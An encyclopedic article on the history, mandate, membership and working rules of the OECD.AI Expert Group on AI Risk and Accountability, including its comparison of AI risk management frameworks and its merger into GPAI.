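# The OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability: origins, mandate and evolution

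## The OECD's first AI expert groups, 2018 to 2022

The OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability is an informal group with members from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and research. It advises the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The group dates from 2023, but its subject goes back to a series of expert groups that began in 2018 with the preparation of the OECD's principles on AI.

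The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of 38 countries that co-operate on economic, social and environmental issues. It works partly through written standards, including decisions, recommendations and agreements (Kowalski and Mackenzie, *OECD Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). On 22 May 2019 the OECD Council, its highest decision-making body, adopted a Recommendation on AI, whose contents are known as the OECD AI Principles. The background text to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the Recommendation as the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

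The Principles consist of five values for anyone who builds or runs AI systems and five recommendations to governments. Under the values, AI systems should benefit people and the planet; respect human rights, democratic values and fairness; be transparent and explainable; and be robust, secure and safe. The people and organisations behind the systems should also be accountable for their proper working. The recommendations cover research funding, the digital ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. The Principles are not legally binding. The Council has revised them twice, in November 2023 to refine the definition of an AI system and in May 2024 to take account of general-purpose and generative AI, as *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* recounts.

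Each value states an aim but doesn't specify how to achieve it. Under the transparency principle, for instance, people affected by an AI system should be able to understand its outcome and challenge it. A bank that uses machine learning to score loan applicants cannot tell from that principle which records to keep or which tests to run. Adam Murray, a US State Department official who chaired the OECD's next expert network, wrote on the OECD's blog that adopting the Principles had been, in a sense, "the easy part". Software, checklists, standards and courses were available to help put them into practice, but these were scattered and hard to find.

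### From the 2018 expert group to ONE AI

In 2018 the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) formed an informal expert group to write a scoping proposal for the Principles, according to the OECD's terms of reference for its experts. The committee was renamed the Digital Policy Committee in 2024. The OECD lists 55 members of the group. National delegations and the European Commission supplied 33, and nine came from the bodies that represent business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers at the OECD. The other 13 were invited experts, including people from OpenAI, DeepMind, MIT and the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the committee, led the group. One subgroup worked on what counts as AI, and another on the life cycle of an AI system, from planning and data collection to operation and monitoring.

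Satisfied with the result, the committee decided in July 2019 to create a standing network, the OECD.AI Network of Experts (ONE AI), to help put the Principles into practice. ONE AI first met in Paris on 26 and 27 February 2020, with experts from 30 countries, the European Commission, the stakeholder bodies and four other international organisations (OECD, 2020). On the second day, the OECD launched its AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI), an online platform for data and analysis on AI policy.

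The session on implementation drew on work already under way. A vice-president of the French company Thales presented a code of conduct, an official from Singapore presented its model governance framework, and Jack Clark of OpenAI discussed the company's use of model cards, short documents that describe what a model does and where it fails. Tyler Gillard, who managed the OECD's division for responsible business conduct, moderated the discussion of codes and governance systems, so his division was involved in this work from the start.

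ONE AI had over 70 members in 2020 and split into three working groups, all of which answered to the committee:

- The first, on classification, looked for a simple way to describe AI systems so that policy makers could tell them apart.
- The implementing group, formally the working group on implementing trustworthy AI, collected good practice for the five values.
- The group on national policies did the same for the five recommendations to governments.

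### The implementing group and its catalogue

The implementing group's work led most directly to the later guidance on risk. In 2020 it had 58 members, and its three moderators were Murray, Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft and Barry O'Brien of IBM. Microsoft and IBM both made tools of the kind the group was comparing.

On 17 June 2020 the members agreed on a concept note, which the OECD published. In it they promised a report on how organisations were applying the five values, and a practical framework to go with it on OECD.AI. They also raised much broader questions. They asked whether AI raises different concerns from earlier technologies, how far existing laws already deal with its risks, and what an organisation should do when two of the principles conflict. They wanted to know where business incentives match the interests of society well enough for self-regulation to work, and where regulation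 might have to align them. They also asked whether anyone could name indicators, such as accuracy or the representativeness of data, that would show whether a system met the Principles.

They began with a survey of practice, which drew 75 submissions, 51% of them from the private sector and only 7% from the public sector. Transparency and fairness were each relevant to about 60% of the submissions, compared with 40% for robustness, security and safety. Each reviewer then received six to eight randomly selected submissions, ranked them by relevance to the Principles and noted their strengths and gaps. Reviewers could not review submissions from their own organisation. The experts wrote 254 reviews, about 3.4 per submission. At six to eight reviews each, that implies between 32 and 42 reviewers.

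The reviewers kept running into the same difficulty, which was that the entries were not the same sort of thing. Some were tools that others could pick up and use. Others described a single application of AI, such as fraud detection, or merely drew attention to a document. The group decided to concentrate on tools, and its report, the OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021), sorts them into three kinds:

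- **Technical** tools work on the system itself. IBM's AI Fairness 360 is an open-source software kit with some 70 measures for detecting bias in data and models and ten algorithms for reducing it.
- **Procedural** tools tell an organisation how to proceed. Denmark's Algorithm Test puts six questions on bias and six on transparency to a company, and turns the answers into recommendations. Risk management tools belong here too.
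- **Educational** tools build knowledge. Finland's *Elements of AI* is a free online course for the general public.

The framework records seven types of information about each tool: its description, origin, category, scope, fit with the Principles, potential for adoption (cost, skills, maturity) and incentives for use. It does not judge the tools' quality, as the OECD acknowledged. In the seven worked examples, staff of the organisations that had made the tools filled in the categories and gave their own subjective ratings of the resources needed. The framework is therefore much more useful for finding a tool than for choosing between two of them. The report did not answer the concept note's wider questions about self-regulation and conflicts between principles.

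The group did all this in ten online meetings. According to the foreword, the committee approved the paper on 15 April 2021, which is puzzling because the group did not agree on the draft until its tenth meeting, on 5 May. Publication followed in June.

The framework was also the blueprint for a public database. Organisations would submit their own tools. The Secretariat, the OECD staff who organise the expert groups and draft their reports, would check each entry for "accuracy and neutrality of information". An entry would be removed if its owner did not respond for two consecutive years. The database went live on OECD.AI in 2023 as the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI. It includes software, standards, research papers and links to commercial auditing services.

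### The World Privacy Forum's review

*Risky Analysis*, a World Privacy Forum report (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), provided an outside test of the catalogue in December 2023. It examined more than 30 items that governments and international bodies had published to help people measure or reduce the risks of AI. Eighteen fully met the report's definition of an AI governance tool, and seven of those (just under 39%) included at least one of three methods that researchers had criticised.

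One of the methods is the four-fifths rule, which US agencies have used since 1978 as a first check for discrimination in hiring. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below four fifths and so generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Under the US guidelines, smaller gaps can also be unlawful and larger ones lawful, depending on the case. Programmers have since written the 80% threshold into general fairness software without these caveats, and people apply it in other countries and to decisions unrelated to jobs.

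The other two methods, SHAP and LIME, are ways of explaining a model's output. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to score how much each input contributed to a prediction. In a model of Californian house prices, local income might score +0.92 and the age of the houses −0.22. LIME builds its explanation from random samples around a single case, so a second run on the same case can produce a different explanation. Both approximate a complicated model with a simpler, linear one, and the approximation can mislead. In one survey that Kaye and Dixon cite, many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not correctly describe what the scores meant.

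The Forum counted the OECD's catalogue among the seven tools and found 15 entries in it that featured the criticised methods. Twelve featured SHAP, LIME or related techniques, and three featured software that draws on the four-fifths rule. The 2021 report had already listed two of the 15, AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's InterpretML, as examples.

Kaye and Dixon's figure of 39% includes any tool that mentions, recommends or incorporates one of the methods, which is a low bar. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is on the list, although one of its documents warns that SHAP and LIME may themselves introduce bias. The sample is small, and the review did not measure whether anyone had made a worse decision because of a listed tool. It also gives a count of 15 without a total for the catalogue, so the count does not provide an error rate. The review does show that methods with well-documented problems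 were included without a warning in a catalogue run by an organisation that governments look to for guidance.

Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, reports that Karine Perset, who led the Secretariat's work on AI governance, agreed with these concerns. Perset said that the OECD could not vet every tool and did not endorse or recommend those in the catalogue, but was working on a way for people to notify it of problems with a tool. Her reply fits the 2021 design, under which the Secretariat checked a tool's description but not its performance. Visitors to an OECD website may not notice that distinction. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, Kate Kaye said that tools need better evaluation before publication, especially when the publisher is so influential.

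*Risky Analysis* criticises the catalogue but builds on its underlying framework. Kaye and Pam Dixon proposed keeping the OECD's structure and adding fields for a tool's validity and reliability, its handling of data, user reviews, and the money and interests behind it. Dixon had sat in the 2018 expert group, and Kaye was a member of the later Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability. In VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, Dixon said that the OECD had shown it was willing to work with the Forum on improvements.

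### The arrangement of March 2022

In early 2022 the Digital Policy Committee turned the expert group on national policies into the Working Party on AI Governance. The new body took the abbreviation AIGO, which the 2018 expert group had also used. Unlike an expert group, which can only advise, a working party consists of government delegates and belongs to the OECD's formal structure. The remaining expert groups then fed their work into the OECD's programme through the working party.

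Andrew Wyckoff, then the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, described the new arrangement in a talk on 22 March 2022. His slides, *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI* (Wyckoff, 2022), show three informal groups supporting AIGO. The classification group had become the Classification and Risk group, the implementing group was now called Tools and Accountability, and a task force dealt with computing capacity for AI.

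The addition of "risk" to the first title reflected a shift in the work from classifying AI systems to assessing their risks. The classification framework, which was ready by then, describes an AI system by its effects on people and the planet, its economic context, its data, its model and its task. This description shows where harm might arise. Wyckoff announced a risk assessment framework that would draw on work in the European Union, the United States and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The aim was to make different risk frameworks interoperable.

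The slides outline a procedure for every stage of a system's life cycle. An organisation would define which principles and people are at stake, assess the risks, mitigate them in proportion to their likelihood and impact, monitor the results, and assure others through audits or certificates. It would assess risks to society as well as to individuals, since many small risks can add up to a large one.

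Both the Classification and Risk group and the Tools and Accountability group now dealt with risk, the second by including risk management frameworks among the procedural tools it gathered. The Tools and Accountability group, by then led by Nozha Boujemaa of IKEA's retail business, Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies and O'Brien of IBM, completed its mandate in early 2023, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Tools & Accountability*, and a new group took up risk and accountability together.

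## How the new group was formed and what it was asked to do

The change from two groups to one took several months, and no public source establishes when the new group first met. Karine Perset gave a talk at the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, on 6 December 2022. An organisation chart in the slides, *OECD & Trustworthy AI* (2022), shows four expert groups under AIGO, one each on AI risk and accountability, AI incidents, computing and climate, and foresight. Neither Classification and Risk nor Tools and Accountability appears on the chart. However, the World Privacy Forum's *OECD Network of Experts on AI* (2023) lists an online Tools and Accountability meeting scheduled for 18 January 2023.

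The chart may have shown a plan, since it also includes the incidents group, which the OECD formalised only in January 2023 (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). By 18 July 2023 the OECD was presenting the risk and accountability group's five tasks to outside audiences, so the group probably began work in the first half of that year.

It is also unclear how far the new group was a merger of the two earlier ones. Its name takes "risk" from one and "accountability" from the other. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* (2023), which was the new group's starting point, lists in its annexes the participants in both older groups as of December 2022. Two of the three leaders of Tools and Accountability, Nozha Boujemaa and Andrea Renda, became co-chairs of the new group with Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE, a German engineering association. But the OECD's page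 on Tools and Accountability does not mention a merger.

Between July and October 2022, members of the classification group reviewed early versions of the OECD's definition of an AI incident, meaning an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm. The incidents group took over that work in 2023. The new group looks most like a successor to Tools and Accountability that also inherited the classification group's work on risk assessment. The same people often moved between these subjects. For example, Perset and Aranda thank Boujemaa, Renda and Hallensleben for contributions to the paper on incidents. The network as a whole had no permanent mandate either. Its parent committee has renewed it every year, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024).

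### The problem of overlapping frameworks

By 2023 many governments and standards bodies agreed that rules for AI should depend on the risk involved, but they were writing separate procedures for dealing with it. The group's OECD web page, *Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability*, lists the main bodies. They include ISO; the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes standards; the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); the European Commission and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC; the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU; UNESCO; and the OECD itself. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also had their own initiatives. Some of the texts covered how an organisation should manage risk in general, while others dealt with the design of a system, its effects on people,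 or the checks it must pass.

The OECD was concerned that incompatible frameworks would make trustworthy AI more complex and costly, and therefore less effective and harder to enforce. For example, a bank that uses one system to score loan applicants in several countries might have to describe the same risk of discrimination several times, in different vocabularies and for different auditors. Enforcement might be harder partly because a regulator cannot easily use an assessment that a company made under another country's rules. The page does not estimate any of these costs.

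The OECD wanted to act before the frameworks became fixed in standards and law. While the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Perset told the Lisbon Council that both over-regulation and under-regulation would cause problems, and that the time to make the rules compatible was "now".

### The five tasks

The mandate sets out five tasks, which build on one another:

1. **Map the frameworks.** The group was to take existing and planned standards, frameworks and guidelines and match their contents to a four-step framework from *Advancing accountability in AI*. The texts were to include those of ISO, IEEE, NIST, the EU and its standards bodies, the OECD, the Council of Europe and UNESCO.
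2. **Compare their terms and find gaps.** One level down, the group was to record where the texts use different words for the same idea, or the same word for different ideas, and what some of them leave out. It could propose common terms "if appropriate".
3. **Turn the comparison into due diligence practice.** The OECD has had guidelines on responsible business conduct for multinational companies since 1976. They ask a company to look for harm in its own operations and among its business partners, and to deal with it. The group was to work out what this means at each stage of an AI system's life cycle.
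4. **Study certification schemes.** A certificate confirms that a product or an organisation meets a given standard. The group was to examine how well such schemes match the OECD's standards on AI and on business conduct, including for generative AI.
5. **Build an interactive online tool.** Organisations would use it to compare frameworks and find methods for identifying, assessing, treating and governing risks. The OECD's existing catalogue listed individual tools, but it did not show how one risk framework relates to another.

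Due diligence was a practical choice. Perset pointed out that 50 countries already followed the OECD's business guidelines, which came with a system for resolving disputes, and described using them for AI as "high returns for minimal effort". The wording of the third task differs slightly between two sources. On the group's page, the task is to translate the group's analysis into good practice. In the slides of Caira (2023), *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks*, that good practice is to "inform development" of due diligence guidelines, which leaves open who would write them.

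The group's tasks did not require it to write a new standard or rank existing ones. Its mandate also did not include finding out whether companies that follow a risk framework cause less harm than those that do not.

### Define, assess, treat, govern

The OECD published *Advancing accountability in AI* on 23 February 2023, as part of a programme on AI and work that the German labour ministry supported. The paper starts from the accountability principle, under which an organisation's duties depend on its role, the context and its ability to act. It then sets out what organisations should do in four steps, which the OECD calls the high-level AI risk management interoperability framework.

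For example, to **define** the problem for a loan-scoring system, a bank records what the system is for, whom it affects, which of the OECD AI Principles are at stake and the criteria for judging the risks. It then **assesses** the risks by identifying what could go wrong, how likely that is and how much harm it would do. The harm may fall on a single applicant who is refused a loan or on society, for example if small errors by many lenders shut one district out of credit. To **treat** the risks, the bank prevents or reduces them in proportion to their likelihood and scale, or stops the activity that causes them. It might correct the training data, have staff review refusals or withdraw the system.

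To **govern** is to oversee the other three steps. The bank monitors and reviews the process, documents it, consults the people concerned and builds attention to risk into its everyday work. The findings of each step feed into the others, so the bank returns to earlier steps, including after the system goes live.

The four-step version revised the five-step procedure that Wyckoff had outlined in March 2022. It was in use by 29 November 2022, when speakers presented it at a workshop that Digital Watch's *Realizing trustworthy AI through stakeholder collaboration* (2022) describes. "Mitigate" had become "treat". Monitoring and auditing, which had belonged to separate steps, now came under "govern", along with documentation, consultation and organisational culture. As a result, "govern" covers much more varied activities than the other steps.

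The chapter on governing also notes that giving auditors more access to a system lets them examine it in more detail but requires its owner to reveal more. The framework does not specify how much access auditors should have.

### Placing NIST's framework within the four steps

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, build or use AI. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. The glossary of the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published in 2026, matches "map" with "define", "measure" with "assess" and "manage" with "treat". The two "govern" functions share a name and much of their content.

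| OECD step | NIST function | What the bank does | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Map | Records the system's purpose, its users and the applicants it affects | "Map" also includes identifying effects on people, which the OECD puts under "assess" |
| Assess | Measure | Compares error and refusal rates between groups of applicants | The OECD ranks risks here, while NIST sets priorities under "manage" |
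| Treat | Manage | Corrects the model, adds human review or withdraws the system | "Manage" also includes monitoring and documentation, which the OECD puts under "govern" |
| Govern | Govern | Names the people responsible, sets policies and reviews how they work | NIST also includes the diversity of the workforce |

The bank could therefore reuse most of its NIST records in an assessment that follows the OECD's steps, but it would have to move some of the four folders' contents as well as relabel the folders.

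Risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is willing to accept, is a good example. In NIST's framework it belongs to "map", as the outline of functions in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) shows. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which proposes a procedure for the most advanced AI models, makes it the first step in risk analysis and evaluation. The work is much the same in both, but a reader who looks under the matching heading may not find it.

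### What the comparison found

By July 2023 the OECD had mapped a selection of risk management frameworks to the four steps. On 18 July Celine Caira, an OECD policy analyst, told a network on AI at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations discussion forum, that the frameworks were "generally aligned". Most of the differences were in the "govern" step.

The OECD published the full report, *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management*, in November 2023. It compared the scope, intended audience and requirements of leading frameworks and standards. The frameworks and standards differed in the order of their steps, their audience, the risks they covered and their terms, but they generally aimed at the same outcome through roughly the same process, according to the summary by Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) in *Steering AI's Future*. The OECD's own abstract is slightly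 more cautious and calls the processes "similar and sometimes functionally equivalent".

The 2026 glossary makes such a comparison term by term, between the OECD's vocabulary and that of NIST's framework, ISO 31000 (a general standard on risk management), ISO/IEC Guide 51 (on safety in standards), IEEE 7000-21 (on ethical concerns in system design), the EU AI Act and the United Nations' principles on business and human rights. For each term, it records the OECD's usage, the usage elsewhere and any difference that matters.

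Some of the differences under "govern" are only in where a framework puts things. Monitoring, for instance, is a separate step in ISO 31000 but part of internal governance in NIST's framework. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* notes that Raz and Hillson's 2005 scheme for general risk management treats governance as part of planning. The paper follows NIST in separating governance from planning, because AI has little regulation and its risk management is still immature.

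The differences in "Govern" could matter more. This function covers who answers for a decision, what an organisation must document and whom it must tell. A regulator or an injured person would need to know these things to hold a company to account. The frameworks therefore agree least on accountability, one of the two subjects in the group's name.

### Whether this agreement amounts to interoperability

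The AI frameworks' agreement on the four steps shows that they belong to a common tradition of risk management, but not that they have the same requirements. The OECD had derived the steps from NIST's framework, ISO 31000 and its own due diligence guidance, among other sources, so a good match with those texts was almost certain. The steps are also so general that Raz and Hillson's scheme of planning, identification, analysis, treatment, and control and monitoring fits them about as well as the AI frameworks do.

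Whether that is enough depends on what interoperability means. Caira gave two examples from the OECD's earlier work on privacy. In one, interoperability is the ability of different legal frameworks to work together so that data can cross borders with consistent protection. In the other, it is a "pragmatic arrangement" for making policies more coherent. A shared outline of four steps meets the second, looser standard, but to meet the first, the bank would need to know that its work under one framework would count under another.

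Differing definitions of risk already make this difficult. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm to public interests and fundamental rights. NIST and ISO 31000 also count positive effects. The OECD's business guidelines cover harm that a company causes, contributes to or is linked to through its business relationships. Suppose the bank buys its scoring model from a supplier that mistreats the workers who label its data. An assessment confined to the model's effects on loan applicants would miss this, but due diligence under the OECD's guidelines should find it.

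There is a similar gap under "treat". NIST's responses to a risk include accepting it or transferring it, for example through insurance. The OECD's guidelines expect a company that has caused or contributed to harm to provide or help provide a remedy. Insurance that covers the bank's losses does not by itself help an applicant whom the bank wrongly refused. The OECD still considers NIST's "manage" function generally consistent with its own recommendations, which is reasonable for the list of actions as a whole, but the difference is important when a company is deciding what it owes a particular person.

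A further obstacle is that matching the OECD's four steps has no legal effect under the EU AI Act, whereas the standards that CEN and CENELEC are preparing will give companies a recognised path to compliance. In 2025 Perset and colleagues still warned that incompatible standards could raise the cost of compliance. They added that certificates for different standards would also have to be compatible, and that some standards depend on measures that may not exist yet for qualities such as explainability.

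The four steps are more useful as an index that helps someone who knows one framework find roughly where to look in another. To reuse work done under one framework for another, a company needs a comparison of individual requirements. The 2026 guidance takes a step towards this by listing related provisions in other texts, such as Article 7 of the EU's directive on corporate due diligence and specific sections of IEEE 7000-21. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) does something similar for NIST's framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, using a machine-readable table of correspondences.

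## Who sits in the group and how its advice reaches governments

Some of the group's members also worked on the frameworks it compared. Elham Tabassi guided the development of NIST's framework as the agency's chief AI adviser, according to her OECD profile. Sebastian Hallensleben, one of the co-chairs, leads the CEN-CENELEC committee that is writing standards to support the EU AI Act. In March 2024 the OECD (2024) told a United Nations advisory board on AI that the European Commission, ISO, CEN-CENELEC and NIST were co-ordinating some of their work on risk scales through the group. The group therefore brought together people working on competing frameworks, as well as advising the OECD.

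### Members and co-chairs

The group has over 100 members, according to the foreword to the OECD's 2026 due diligence guidance. They represent governments, civil society, workers, and large and small companies from across the AI supply chain. The foreword gives no breakdown by sector and names no members, but the OECD's online profiles identify some. Juraj Čorba is an official at the Slovak ministry responsible for digital policy, and Tatjana Evas is a legal and policy officer at the European Commission. Till Klein led work on trustworthy AI at appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies use AI. The OECD also lists a former participant from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners.

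The OECD assigns each person a stakeholder type, but these labels are a poor basis for counting members by sector. Klein appears under "academia". Tabassi still appears under "government", although she has left NIST for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Nozha Boujemaa has worked for two large retailers while co-chair, but her OECD profile places her in the "technical community". A count by label would probably understate the presence of business.

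In 2024 the OECD listed Boujemaa of IKEA, Hallensleben of VDE and Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, as the group's co-chairs. Boujemaa has since moved to Decathlon, a French sports retailer, and Hallensleben to Resaro, a company that tests AI systems. Their profiles still describe both as co-chairs, and a later OECD event biography does the same for Renda. There is no sign of successors.

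The OECD's rules for its expert groups call for a balance between government, the private sector and civil society among the co-chairs. This group's three co-chairs lack that balance, since none of them worked for a government and only Renda could represent civil society, if a policy think tank counts. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Incidents* shows a different imbalance in a related group, where three of the four co-chairs came from NIST or the European Commission and none came from a company. The OECD has not broken its rules, because they require only efforts towards a balance.

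The three co-chairs were also all at European organisations in 2024 and had close ties to EU policy. Boujemaa had been vice-chair of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Renda had been a member, according to his OECD profile. This experience was useful for comparing other frameworks with the EU's, but it gave the leadership a narrower outlook than might have suited a group meant to connect frameworks from several continents.

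### The terms of reference

Under the OECD's 2024 terms of reference for its expert groups, OECD countries, partner countries and the European Commission can nominate experts. So can four bodies that represent outside interests at the OECD: Business at OECD (BIAC), the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) and the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC). A delegate emails the candidate's qualifications to the Secretariat, which passes them to the co-chairs, who decide whether to invite the candidate.

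Each of the 38 OECD countries may nominate up to two members per group, and each of the four bodies may appoint up to two. Together they can supply at most 84 people. A group of more than 100 must therefore include others, such as observers, officials from partner countries and international organisations, or experts whom the co-chairs and Secretariat invited. The Secretariat can use such invitations to fill gaps in expertise or improve the balance of regions, genders and sectors.

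The four bodies have only eight of those 84 places, but they can nominate more people as observers, who have the same role as members except that members may get priority when a meeting room is short of space.

Experts serve for one year, after which the co-chairs decide whether to renew their place, taking into account their interest, their attendance and the expertise the group needs. The Secretariat keeps the attendance record. Participation usually depends on an expert's job, so experts who change employer must tell the Secretariat and the body that nominated them. That body can then keep the expert or choose a replacement.

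The groups meet online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, or six to nine times a year. If 100 people attended and shared the time equally, each would have less than a minute to speak. Members therefore have to do much of the detailed work in writing between meetings, by email or on a shared platform. The OECD expects co-chairs to spend three to five hours a month on preparation.

Members receive no fee, and the OECD does not normally cover their travel. Meeting online keeps their costs low, but unpaid work is still easier for an official or a company's policy staff than for someone at a small charity. Larger organisations can also follow a subject through several OECD bodies at once. Business at OECD reports that members of its digital policy committee meet online twice a month and attend OECD sessions at every level, from ministerial meetings to expert groups.

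The group's discussions are confidential. The Secretariat records each meeting for its own use, sends participants a summary, and may publish a version that does not attribute remarks to individuals. Participants may not share the group's documents without permission. *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) is an example of what the OECD can publish under such rules. It covers the first meeting of a related group, held under the Chatham House Rule, which let participants use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. There seems to be no comparable public summary for the risk and accountability group.

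Participants must also avoid conflicts of interest and anything that looks like one. A person with a conflict can leave the relevant discussion or send a replacement, and the Secretariat and co-chairs handle each case individually. The terms do not provide for a public register of interests, which is a weakness in a group whose members often have a professional stake in its subject. For example, Hallensleben's position at CEN-CENELEC gives him detailed knowledge of European standards, which is a good reason to have him in the group, but it is also a potential conflict because the group's tasks include comparing those standards with others.

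### How the group decides

The co-chairs aim for full consensus, which requires only that no one objects to a text or recommendation at the group's last meetings or through its official channels. If some people object, the co-chairs can accept rough consensus, which the terms define as a broad majority of at least half the participants plus one.

Support from 51 of 100 participants would be enough for rough consensus, although few people would call that a broad majority. The rule also takes no account of who objects, so a recommendation could pass even if all the trade unionists or all the company representatives opposed it. The terms do not specify whether the majority is of the whole group or of those at the meeting. There is no fixed quorum, so the co-chairs judge at the start of each meeting whether enough people are present.

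When the group cannot reach even rough consensus, the Secretariat may still use the discussion in a report if it describes the disagreement neutrally. After a comment period closes, the group reopens a question only if it has new information and a consensus to do so. These rules stop a small minority from blocking the work. They also mean that a published report does not prove that the experts agreed with it, unless the Secretariat records their level of agreement.

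### From a draft to an approved text

The Secretariat writes the group's reports, which should accurately reflect the experts' deliberations and choices. It also selects the co-chairs after consulting member countries and experts, prepares the agendas with the co-chairs, and takes the notes. The experts can object to a draft, but they are volunteers who meet for 90 minutes about every two months, so they have little chance to rewrite one. The Secretariat probably has the most influence when a discussion is inconclusive, because its staff then have to decide which points to include and how much weight to give them.

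The text then goes to AIGO, which oversees and directs the OECD's work on AI policy. Its delegates, who according to the OECD are mainly national officials responsible for AI policy, can ask for changes. The Digital Policy Committee, which sits above AIGO, decides whether to approve the text and declassify it for publication.

OECD committees normally decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up a text that nearly all the experts support. In the example of error rates, delegates could change "publish" to "consider publishing", or remove the recommendation. The terms of reference do not require them to keep the experts' wording or explain their changes.

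An expert group is not an official OECD body and cannot issue guidance on the OECD's behalf, so the 2026 guidance is an OECD publication "based on the work" of the group. According to the OECD, the Digital Policy Committee and the Investment Committee, which jointly oversaw the project, approved and declassified the guidance on 26 January 2026.

The advisers and the officials who receive their advice partly overlap. Čorba has chaired AIGO since January 2024 while also belonging to the expert group, according to the Oxford Martin School's *AI Governance Initiative Event*. Evas is also listed in both bodies. Čorba led Slovakia's negotiations on the EU AI Act and on the Council of Europe's convention on AI, according to his OECD profile. Officials in this position can save time by warning the experts early about proposals that governments will not accept, but the overlap makes it harder to know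 whether a recommendation was the experts' best advice or a version already adjusted to what governments wanted.

The main advantage of this arrangement is breadth. Company engineers, trade unionists and regulators can discuss a draft before governments have settled their positions, and the co-chairs can bring in a specialist the group lacks without a formal decision by member countries. The advisory stage can also be quick, since the experts do not need every government's agreement to compare frameworks or test an idea, but governments still have to agree on the final text.

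The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot trace who was responsible for what. Trade unions and civil society groups, for example, had representatives in the expert group, and TUAC, CSISAC and OECD Watch, a network of organisations that monitors the OECD's standards for business, also reviewed the text of the 2026 guidance separately. In its *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch reports that it spent two years pressing for the strongest possible text and was disappointed by the result. TUAC objects in *Risk-agnostic approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* that the guidance gives workers information and consultation but no part in deciding how to reduce risks.

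These complaints show that an organisation with a place in the group gets a hearing but does not control the outcome. Neither the complaints nor the published guidance shows who rejected the stronger proposals. A majority of the experts may have opposed them, the Secretariat may have left them out of a draft, or governments may have removed them later.

### The merger with GPAI

In July 2024 the OECD combined its AI work with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments with its own network of experts. Fifteen founding members had launched GPAI in 2020, and the OECD hosted its secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Talks on a replacement agreement failed. A GPAI concept note (2024) explains that, after a six-month extension, members had to choose between a secretariat outside the OECD and a joint partnership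 with it. They chose the partnership, which kept GPAI's name, avoided duplicate staff and cut the annual fee for countries outside the OECD from €54,000 to €20,000.

The partnership has three governing bodies. A Council of ministers gives general direction. A Plenary of all member governments meets at least twice a year and approves work by consensus, and a smaller Steering Group prepares its decisions. Under the plan, the OECD's network of experts, ONE AI, would merge with GPAI's into a single expert community. The concept note lists AI risk and accountability among the six ONE AI groups that would join, alongside four from GPAI on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The Secretariat would then look for gaps and duplication among the groups.

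The plan offered the risk and accountability group a more direct connection to governments. Its co-chairs would attend the Plenary as observers and sit on the Steering Group, at least for the rest of 2024. They could propose topics for discussion but would have no vote. Governments would also see work sooner, because the Secretariat would send an outline to the Steering Group and the Plenary before it wrote the full document. This would reduce the risk of a late rejection but would also let governments narrow a project before the experts had developed it. The plan set no time limit on an expert's participation, whereas the terms of reference gave experts one-year places.

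The concept note also proposed a way for experts to publish work outside the official programme, under a separate brand and without money from the partnership's budget. Member governments would have three weeks to comment, but the work would not need the Plenary's approval. This could make authorship much clearer than it is in a report that passes through the Secretariat and two layers of government delegates. There is no evidence that the risk and accountability group has published anything this way.

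The expert community now has over 500 specialists, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, and the partnership has 46 member countries plus the EU. ONE AI had 88 members in its early days, according to ALLAI's *Catelijne Muller becomes member of OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE.AI)*. The risk and accountability group could make up about a fifth of the community, although many people belong to several groups. Boujemaa and Tabassi, for instance, are each listed in four.

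The group's position within this larger community is less certain. The OECD's current summary of the Steering Group mentions representatives of countries, business, civil society and GPAI's expert centres, but not the co-chairs of working groups, who may have lost their seats. Barry O'Brien of IBM, who had co-chaired the earlier Tools and Accountability group, was nominated for the Steering Group in 2025 as a business representative, according to his OECD profile.

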